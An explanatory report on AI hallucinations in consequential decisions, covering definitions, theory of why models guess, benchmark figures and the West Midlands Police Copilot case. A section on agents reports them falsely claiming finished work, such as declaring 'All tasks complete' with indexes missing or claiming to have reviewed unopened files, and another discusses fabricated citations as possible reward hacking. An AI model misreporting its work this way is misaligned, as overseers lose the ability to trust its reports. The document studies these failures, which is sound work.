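# Generative AI hallucinations in high-stakes decisions: model output as one input, with a named person accountable

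## What counts as a hallucination, and what makes a decision high-stakes?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Its best-known form is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. A hallucination is a model output that presents something false, or something its source does not support, as fact. Lawyers, doctors, police officers and civil servants now use language models to draft documents that other people act on, so a false sentence can influence a court ruling or a patient's treatment.

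In an invented example, an inspector writes a forty-page report on one of a company's homes for elderly people. Page 31 notes that the fire doors on the third floor failed their test and are waiting to be replaced. An assistant asks a language model for a one-page summary. The summary includes the sentence "All fire doors passed inspection in March," and the assistant pastes it into a briefing note. The regional manager reads the note, sees no cause for concern, and moves twelve residents to the third floor.

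The sentence about the doors is a hallucination, and propagation is its spread into the note and then into the manager's decision. The sentence lost its provenance, the record of where a claim came from, when the assistant pasted it, so the manager cannot tell from the note that a model wrote it. The assistant could have acted as a reviewer, a person who checks a model's output before anyone uses it, but never opened the inspector's report. The firm that built the model is the provider, and the care company is the deployer. It is less clear whether anyone here is an accountable person, meaning a named individual who has authority over the decision, must explain it and bears consequences for making it badly. The manager decided, but she may never have agreed to answer for a summary she did not know a model had written.

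A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. From all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of writing, followed by further training towards answers that people or automatic graders rate well. When a model writes that a fire door passed inspection, nothing in this process checks the sentence against the door. Including the inspector's report in the model's input makes the right answer more likely, and often that is enough, but "passed" and "failed" fit the grammar equally well. When a person writes smoothly and precisely about fire doors, readers assume that the writer has looked into the matter, but they can't infer this from a model's writing. *What Hallucinations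 Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) points out that current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output looks plausible, including the false ones.

### Four kinds of bad output

The simplest kind of hallucination is an invented fact or source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format.

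Invented sources can do more damage than invented dates, because a citation is meant to save the reader some checking. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services published new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, with references to public health studies. Local governments and non-profit organisations sued. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) quotes a declaration whose author could not find five of the seven cited articles as cited. Two seemed to be entirely invented, and the other three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals. The judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that AI wrote them. The judge blocked the new conditions while the case continues, mostly because the department had not explained them; the references were one point among many.

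A second kind of error contradicts the document the model is summarising. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. In the model's summary, the company "exceeded analyst expectations". The revenue figure and the chief executive's name are correct, which makes the reversal easy to miss. The sentence about the fire doors is an error of this kind.

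Whether an output contradicts the truth depends on what counts as true. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it departs from the passage, but a researcher who tests general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses the word to state what counts as true for the task, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For a summary in a briefing note, the source document normally takes precedence.

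Their formal definition counts an output as a hallucination only if it contains at least one false claim. Claims that nobody can verify count as "unknown". Research on summaries has long used a wider test, under which any statement the source does not support is a hallucination, even if it is true. The wider test suits decisions better. If the inspector never tested the doors, "All fire doors passed" gives the manager no grounds to move anyone, even if the doors turn out to be sound.

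When a model confidently classifies something without an adequate basis, the whole problem is the same lack of support. Suppose a benefits office asks a model to sort claims into "likely genuine" and "likely fraudulent", and the model labels a file "likely fraudulent" when it holds only a name, an address and a blank form. A reviewer has no invented source to look up and no contradicted passage to find, and the label might even be right. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its model o3 with questions about images that the testers had removed, the model still gave an answer 86.7% of the time. This single test of a 2025 model is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but not of how common it is today.

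The last kind comes from agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, with little or no human input between steps. An agent usually ends a job with an account of what it did, and that account can be false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who found that an agent had never updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to give every table in a database the same indexes, the structures that speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete," but for some tables its code stopped before it created the indexes.

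False reports of this kind are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, for 1,140 runs in all, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. Even under a lenient standard, where a single line unique to a file counted as touching it, the agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the system's own records show to be false. In one set of tasks with everyday apps,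 false success made up 75.8% of failures among the agent designs that announce when they have finished.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish an agent's false claims about its own work from hallucinations, because the evidence against these claims is in the agent's own records rather than in the outside world. The distinction helps engineers, who can check the log. But a manager who reads "I reviewed all forty files" is reading a false statement presented as fact, and she will probably not see the log.

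### Errors that resemble hallucinations

Deception requires an aim to mislead, but none of the four kinds does. Smyth and colleagues deliberately ask only whether the agent did the work it reported. Researchers studying strategic deception, by contrast, typically give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide, then watch what it does. A reader can rarely tell from a single false sentence in a note whether the model was trying to mislead.

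Researchers also disagree about whether errors that training encourages count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues would use the term only when the model's internal picture of the world is wrong, excluding cases where training has pushed it to sound certain despite doubt. Kalai and colleagues treat that same pressure as a main reason hallucinations persist. Defining hallucinations by the output alone avoids this disagreement and relies only on what the manager has.

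Outdated data is a different problem from hallucination. A model's training text ends at some date, and without a search tool the model has no record of later events. If a summary accurately repeats last year's figure from last year's document, the figure may be outdated, but the summary is not a hallucination. The distinction is less clear when a model is asked who runs an agency today and names the previous director without warning that the answer may be outdated. Kim and colleagues would count that as a hallucination if no rewording of the question produced the right name. The model would still need newer information, because a more careful prompt cannot supply a name it never had.

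Sometimes an unclear question causes the error. A manager who asks whether "the doors" passed, without naming the building, may get an accurate answer about the wrong one. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists vague and incomplete goals among the triggers of agents' errors and suggests that agents ask the user to clarify. Kim and colleagues propose a test that puts the same question in about ten different wordings, without adding information. If any wording brings out the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", though they know it was Noah. If every wording fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a "confabulation". They class a reply of "I don't know" as abstention and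 do not count it as hallucination.

Some researchers prefer "fabrication" to "hallucination", or "confabulation", a clinical term for false memories produced without intent to deceive. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", meaning speech made without regard for truth, and other critics object to any word that treats software as a mind. Definitions also vary. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of the research papers they audited defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, so two published hallucination rates may measure different things.

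### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes, or material, if an error in it would seriously harm someone's life, health, liberty, rights or finances, or would be hard to undo. The stakes depend on how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it would affect, and how long the error would probably go unnoticed.

Severity alone can make a decision high-stakes, so severity and reach do not simply add up to a score. A wrong drug dose is high-stakes even though it affects one patient, while a poor film recommendation can reach millions and still matter very little. *Use and outputs*, guidance from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), makes a similar distinction. It advises that a system that suggests a film may not need a person to check it, but that a person should always be involved in big decisions about money, health or the law.

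Reversibility is easy to misjudge, because an institution can often restore money without restoring what the money was for. In the US grants case, King County in Washington State had lost its funding for a study of a pregnancy prevention programme. The county told the court that within two months it could no longer pay for the evaluation, and that three years of data collection would largely go to waste. A later ruling could return the grant, but by then the study might be past saving. (The county blamed the new policy and the loss of its grant for this, and not the doubtful references in particular.)

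South Africa's draft national AI policy shows that the other factors don't always occur together. According to the African News Agency, Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Journalists then raised doubts about its references. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) recounts that the minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April after at least 10% of its academic references were found to be fictitious. Peyton (2026), in *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, quotes Malatsi's view that unverified AI citations were "the most plausible explanation". The policy would have applied to the whole country. But the error was found within weeks, while the draft was still open for comment, so the main harm was embarrassment and delay. If the fictitious references had been found two years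 later, regulators and companies might already have relied on them.

The stakes therefore depend on how the output is used. The false statement "All fire doors passed inspection in March" harms nobody in a mock note for a training course. On an insurance form it could void a policy, and in the manager's briefing note it could lead to deaths. The provider cannot know in advance how a deployer will use the model. The model's average accuracy is not enough to judge whether a use is acceptable either, because an error rate that is tolerable for the training course may be reckless to accept for the room allocation.

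### The decision chain and the two-part principle

A model's output can lead to harm through a decision chain, which runs from the output through notes, reports and recommendations to a decision and the action that follows. In the invented case, the chain runs from the summary to the briefing note, then to the manager's decision and the residents' move. At each step, someone can catch the error, but the signs that something is wrong can also get lost. People lose such signs even without a model. The judge in the grants case wrote of studies that "appear either not to exist" or not to support the claims attached to them, but the headline on Vohnoutka (2026), in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, says the judge found that the department "Used Fake Sources". With agents, several steps may pass before a person checks the work, and Lin and colleagues warn that an error in an early step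 can accumulate through the later ones.

A common remedy is to treat the model's output as one input to the decision, which somebody weighs alongside other evidence, and to make a named person answer for the decision. The New Zealand guidance describes the first part, with a human consistently making the final decision, "informed by an AI output". The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) comes close to the second, since human review under that policy requires a responsible individual to confirm that the output is correct, appropriate for use and "something they are willing to stand behind".

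In the care home, the first part would require the manager to compare the summary with the inspector's report, or telephone the building, before she moved anyone. The second would make her the named person responsible for the move and require her to explain it to the residents' families if it went wrong. Either part can fail on its own. A manager may weigh her sources carefully in a company where nobody is accountable for decisions, or she may sign for a decision without the time or information to check it, in which case her signature protects nobody. Malatsi said that the South African lapse proved why "vigilant human oversight" of AI is critical. DLA Piper pointed out that the draft policy had itself championed that principle, and Cabinet had approved the draft twice with the fictitious references in it.

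## Why do models still state false things, and how often?

Both stages of a language model's training leave it prone to false statements. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, and post-training then steers it towards highly rated answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) explained how hallucinations arise in pretraining and why post-training has not removed them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) refines the argument and tests it on newer models.

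### How true text can produce false statements

Some false statements come from false training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true.

The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is marking statements as valid or invalid. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns each statement a probability. Mark a statement "valid" if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and "invalid" otherwise. With |V| as the number of valid statements, the result is:

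error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements it would mark "valid" and the share of real text made up of those same statements. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

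The factor of 2 comes from the way the quiz mixes its items. If the model marks a false statement "valid", that statement has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's writing but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the quiz errors. If the model marks true statements "invalid", they are statements it gives low probability. In a calibrated model, low-probability statements together make up about the same share of the output as of real text. True statements can account for only a small part of that share, at most |V|/|E|, so false ones must make up the rest.

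Spelling follows patterns, so a model does well on a spelling quiz and rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for picking the right date over the 364 wrong ones. On a quiz where half the dates are true, it can do no better than mark every date "invalid", which gets the true half wrong. Doubling that 50% quiz error rate gives an error rate close to 100% when the model states such birthdays itself.

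The share of facts that appear exactly once in a training text gives an estimate of how much is missing from it. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once. Roughly one in five of her next sightings should be of a species she hasn't logged before. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Such models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

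The full bound subtracts 2/|E|, δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the 20% becomes a floor of about 18% for 100 million examples but falls below 8% for one million, so the simple rule needs a lot of data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns support the predicted link between one-off facts and hallucination. But *Innovation* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bound, under weaker assumptions, no longer sets a meaningful minimum once the training text is large enough. Its replacement bound implies that a model that produces statements beyond its training text must hallucinate at a rate comparable to how often it produces them.

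None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But that proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which a care company would much prefer to an invented fire inspection.

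### Why tests reward guessing

Models often answer when they could abstain, and the way they are tested encourages this. Most tests score an answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose models, training data and methods partly by such scores, which favours models that guess.

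Kalai and colleagues report OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. If accuracy is the only measure, o4-mini scores two points higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues would state the scoring rule in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

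p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering at t = 0.75 is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The expected score falls to 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point at t = 0.9, so it should abstain.

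Applying the rule to OpenAI's figures gives these scores per 100 questions:

| | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody had told either model about penalties, so the table shows only how much the ranking depends on the scoring. The *Nature* study did tell Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule, and tested them on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered.

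Kalai and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. Without a stated rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Objections and later results

Stating a threshold helps only if the model acts on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen. The wording strongly affected how often the models abstained, while the threshold had almost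 no effect. Larger models may do better, as those in the *Nature* study did, but a deployer can't assume that a stated threshold will control a small open model.

Training can help. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to adapt to the threshold, and their hallucination rate on hard mathematics problems fell quickly as the threshold rose. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model only one threshold, while settings with different stakes, such as a hospital and a quiz, need different ones.

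A harder problem is whether a model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this ability discrimination and distinguishes it from calibration. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to discard. In the paper's simulation, a model with realistic discrimination and a 25% error rate had to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. With discrimination at the top of the range that researchers usually report for factual questions, it still lost about 28%. If Yona and colleagues are right, developers have reduced errors mostly by teaching models more facts, and models that abstain when unsure will continue to withhold many correct answers. They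 propose that models express doubt in words instead, so that users still get the uncertain answer but know to check it.

Models make some errors with confidence. Liu and colleagues object that abstention cannot correct a model's inaccurate representation of the world, since confidence in a wrong answer gives no signal to abstain. Post-training can also distort a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

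Business incentives add to the pressure from tests. The academic Wei Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that working out how uncertain an answer is takes more computing than guessing. Xing thinks better scoring rules will not be enough while these incentives stay the same. This seems right for consumer chatbots, but a hospital or court has more reason to pay for a model that abstains.

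Asking a model for sources can lead it to invent them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models before and after post-training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that only look well supported, but Naboulsi calls that "possibly, but not proven", because the models may just be following the instruction to cite something. In both cases, telling a model to add references is a poor safeguard unless somebody looks them up.

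### What retrieval leaves unsolved

Many commercial systems now search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the model's input, a method known as retrieval. This reduces errors because the input now contains facts the model would otherwise have to guess, such as a birthday in the quiz that appeared once or never in its training data.

The search may still fail, and right-or-wrong scoring then rewards a guess. The model may also misread what the search finds. *CalibraRL* (2026) found an average gap of about 32 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in a model working with retrieved documents. Many of the wrong answers had confidence above 80%. Some errors occur even when the model has the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The question contained the whole word,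 but the model processes tokens such as "EEP", not single letters.

False attribution is the most troublesome remaining error for professional work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how the legal database Lexis plans to label suspect citations. The categories include wholly fictional cases and real cases with a fictional quotation or ruling attached. Retrieval helps a model cite real cases, but the model still writes the account of what each case decided. A reviewer who checks only that the case exists will miss errors in that account.

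In a 2025 article cited by the UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The tools they tested are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### What current rates measure

The best recent figures for factual recall come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first at its highest setting, answering 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise abstentions, was 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly. It abstained or gave a partial answer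 on the other 9% or so.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.2, this is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%. For a deployer, 12% is the chance of getting a wrong answer to a question like those in the test, and 57% is the chance that the model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 4%.

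A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much either, because a model can get one by declining to answer almost every question. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the board, at 8%, and Artificial Analysis ranked another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, lowest on an earlier version, at 1%.

Progress has still been fast. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, with barely more right answers than wrong ones. The top score is now 67, even though the firm has since removed the questions that had become too easy. But Fable 5.2's results fit Yona and colleagues' account. It answers far more questions correctly than its predecessors did, but when it fails to give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining to answer.

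Summaries need a different test, because the facts are already in the input. The firm Vectara measures how often models add or change something when they summarise a document. *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish, lists Vectara's results for March 2026. The rates were 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and 12.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced all four. GPT-5 had earlier scored 1.4%, but on an older set of documents, so the difference between its score and GPT-5.2's does not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

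In law, newer tests grade whole pieces of work instead of answers to research questions. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice. Graders compare each piece of work with the task's source documents and give it no credit if it contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is, much as a court would. But the score combines hallucinations with every other kind of failure, so it can't show whether the 17% to 33% rate has fallen. Naboulsi's questions about case law can't show this either, because they test open models, not commercial research tools.

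The medical figures are harder to interpret. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study of a generative tool built into a hospital's patient records. "Twelve percent of time" could refer to answers, summaries or single statements, and a doctor would need to know which. The study also found that the tool ignored the vast majority of the patient records. A hallucination rate doesn't count such omissions, though they can mislead a doctor as badly as a hallucination can.

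Transcription errors are harder to check because the source is audio. *New sources of inaccuracy* reports that OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper invented misleading content in transcripts of medical conversations. To find such an error, someone has to listen to the recording again or remember what the patient said.

The rate also depends on the topic. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study of scientific subjects with a broad consensus, in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were false. An earlier study that Naboulsi cites put the figure at 18% for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-3.5. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some models gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.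 A benefits office in Wales could learn little about that risk from a model's high average score on general knowledge.

The grader affects the result even when the questions and answers are the same. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that language models used as graders often mark fluent errors as correct. When Moon compared graders on 240 replies, a language model agreed with the checked labels on 97.1% of them and a simple text-matching program on only 83.8%. A difference of a few points between two published rates may therefore come from the grading. Models can be safely compared only if they took the same version of the same test, with the same rule for abstentions and the same grader. A deployer learns even more by testing models on its own documents.

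### What a 1% rate means in a large organisation

Suppose 10,000 employees each use five AI-written summaries every working day. If 1% of the summaries contain a false statement, the organisation receives 500 flawed summaries a day, or 110,000 in a year of 220 working days. Most will do no harm, but if one in a thousand feeds into a material decision, that is 110 such decisions a year.

The unit of measurement matters here too. Suppose instead that each summary contains 20 statements and 1% of all statements are false. The organisation then receives 10,000 false statements a day. If errors occur independently, about 18% of its summaries contain at least one. A supplier could advertise "99% accurate" in either case. Errors can also build up when agents work through many steps.

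Lower error rates reduce the harm but also make each error harder to find. If 1% of summaries are flawed, an employee who reads five a day sees a flawed one about every four weeks. At 0.1%, she sees one in 200 working days, while the organisation as a whole still receives 11,000 flawed summaries a year. A manager who spot-checks 100 summaries has a 37% chance of finding no error at the 1% rate, and a 90% chance at 0.1%. After a few clean samples, she could easily decide that checking is a waste of time.

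The errors that remain are also unlikely to be obvious. Models now do well on the widely repeated facts that a reader would recognise, but they are weaker on details that appear only once, in a single obituary or inspection report. The regional manager in the care home would notice if a summary named the wrong capital of France, but she would not know if it was wrong about the fire doors on the third floor.

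## How does a false output become part of an official decision?

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, with Maccabi's supporters barred from the ground. Three weeks earlier, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group had advised Aston Villa to give them no tickets. The city council convenes this group of officials, police and other bodies to advise on safety at sports grounds. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban and later wrote a report explaining why. The report mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never took place and was a hallucination produced by Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

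Official investigations have since traced this hallucination in unusual detail. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the chief inspector of constabulary, whose team collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) gives the conclusions of MPs who questioned the police twice.

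### From a search to a police report

When British police run a large event, a gold commander usually sets the strategy and a silver commander writes the tactical plan. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Guildford (2026), a letter from the chief constable to MPs, gives the dates of the steps that followed. The manager emailed the results the same day to the silver commander, who noted them in his plan. On 17 September the manager briefed the first gold meeting on them. The match then appeared in the report dated 23 October, which the force gave to the Safety Advisory Group for its meeting the next day.

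The intelligence manager had the easiest chance to catch the error. West Ham did play that day, but any list of the season's results would have shown that they beat the Greek club Olympiacos 1-0. The police also had a national football intelligence system, which held nothing about Maccabi playing in Britain. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs this was because Maccabi had played there but nobody had recorded any incidents (Home Affairs Committee, *Football Policing*, 2026). The empty result was therefore mildly reassuring about Maccabi's fans. A football officer treated it as a gap and searched Google, while the intelligence manager used Copilot.

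The silver commander could have asked where the match came from before he put it in his plan. Guildford's letter does not record whether the email named Copilot. When MPs asked about the match, the force's leaders could not say how it had got into the report. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and that nobody at first told the chief constable or Mike O'Hara, who had become gold commander on 17 October. An employee who uses a tool without permission has a reason not to mention it, but no investigation has established that this happened here.

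At the gold meeting, the obvious follow-up was to ask how Maccabi's fans had behaved at West Ham. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that he would have expected someone to ask the Metropolitan Police, the London force. One phone call would have exposed the error. According to UK Parliament's transcript, when the MP Paul Kohler asked why nobody had made that call, Guildford replied that the item was "irrelevant". He may well be right, and that helps explain why the error survived. People tend not to check a detail that doesn't seem to affect the decision, even though it makes the report look thorough.

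The force should have made its last internal check in October. Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had not helped prepare the report. The silver commander wrote it, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The advisory group's chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight" that the group might place on it, but the group did not test what it received. The committee accepted that the group's members would not want to second-guess the police, but thought they should still have questioned the account, since much of it concerned events on the public record.

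Lord Mann recognised the error because he knew the subject and had attended Maccabi's real last match in Britain, against Chelsea. On 1 December he told MPs that West Ham had never played the club.

### Three explanations and their consequences

Guildford gave evidence straight after Lord Mann. He accepted that the match was wrong and said he had been told it came from "social media scraping", which means collecting posts from social networks. Kohler asked whether the force had done an AI search. "No, not at all," Guildford replied. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force had "got to the bottom of" the error. He said an officer had simply googled the fixture, and added, "We do not use AI." O'Hara also told MPs that nobody had used AI.

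Guildford said he learned about Copilot three days later, and he then wrote to correct his evidence. Another member of the force had already told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination". The Google search had also happened, so the second explanation was partly true. The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Like the match, the explanations had been passed from person to person within the force, and each time the chief constable repeated what others had told him without seeing the search itself.

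The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in Guildford's leadership, according to The JC. Guildford retired in January. Jacques (2026), in *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations*, reports his view that a "political and media frenzy" had become detrimental to the force. He received £57,800 when he left (Coventry Observer, *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*, 2026).

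The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, began its own investigation in January. In August IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford's alleged failure concerns scrutiny of the report. The IOPC has yet to decide whether anyone has a case to answer.

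### How much did the invented match matter?

The invented match probably had almost no effect on the original ban. The advisory group decided on 16 October, eight days before it received the report. Cooke's team reviewed recordings of the police's spoken briefings to the group on 7 and 16 October, and he attributed the West Ham error to the later report, not to either briefing. The gold meeting had heard about the match on 17 September, when the force still planned to welcome Maccabi's fans, so nobody had looked for the match to justify a ban. The sentence about the match also didn't mention any trouble, and a recent trouble-free visit to London would, if anything, have been a reason to let the fans come.

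The force changed its position because of events in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax. Violence broke out between some Maccabi fans and local people, and attacks on Maccabi fans followed. On 1 October 2025 a West Midlands chief inspector discussed these events with Dutch police commanders on a video call. In his review of the force's decision, Roberts described the information from that call as the "tipping point". The force also had intelligence that some people in Birmingham intended to "arm themselves" against the visitors.

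The match had one later chance to affect the outcome, when the group met again on 24 October after public criticism of the ban. Its chair called this "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" that would rely on the written report. The ban stayed in place. The IOPC describes the report as having "underpinned" the decision, but that can be true only of the second consideration, because the original decision came before the report existed.

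A false answer can also do harm by ending a search. If the intelligence manager had found the Chelsea match, the force would have learned that about 3,000 Maccabi fans had attended and could have asked the Metropolitan Police about them, though it probably would not have. Cooke found that the force consulted only the Dutch police about Maccabi's fans, and apparently not forces in other countries where the club had played more recently.

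The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report. The other seven concerned Amsterdam:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 police officers were deployed | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200 |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
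| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single alleged assault on one driver |
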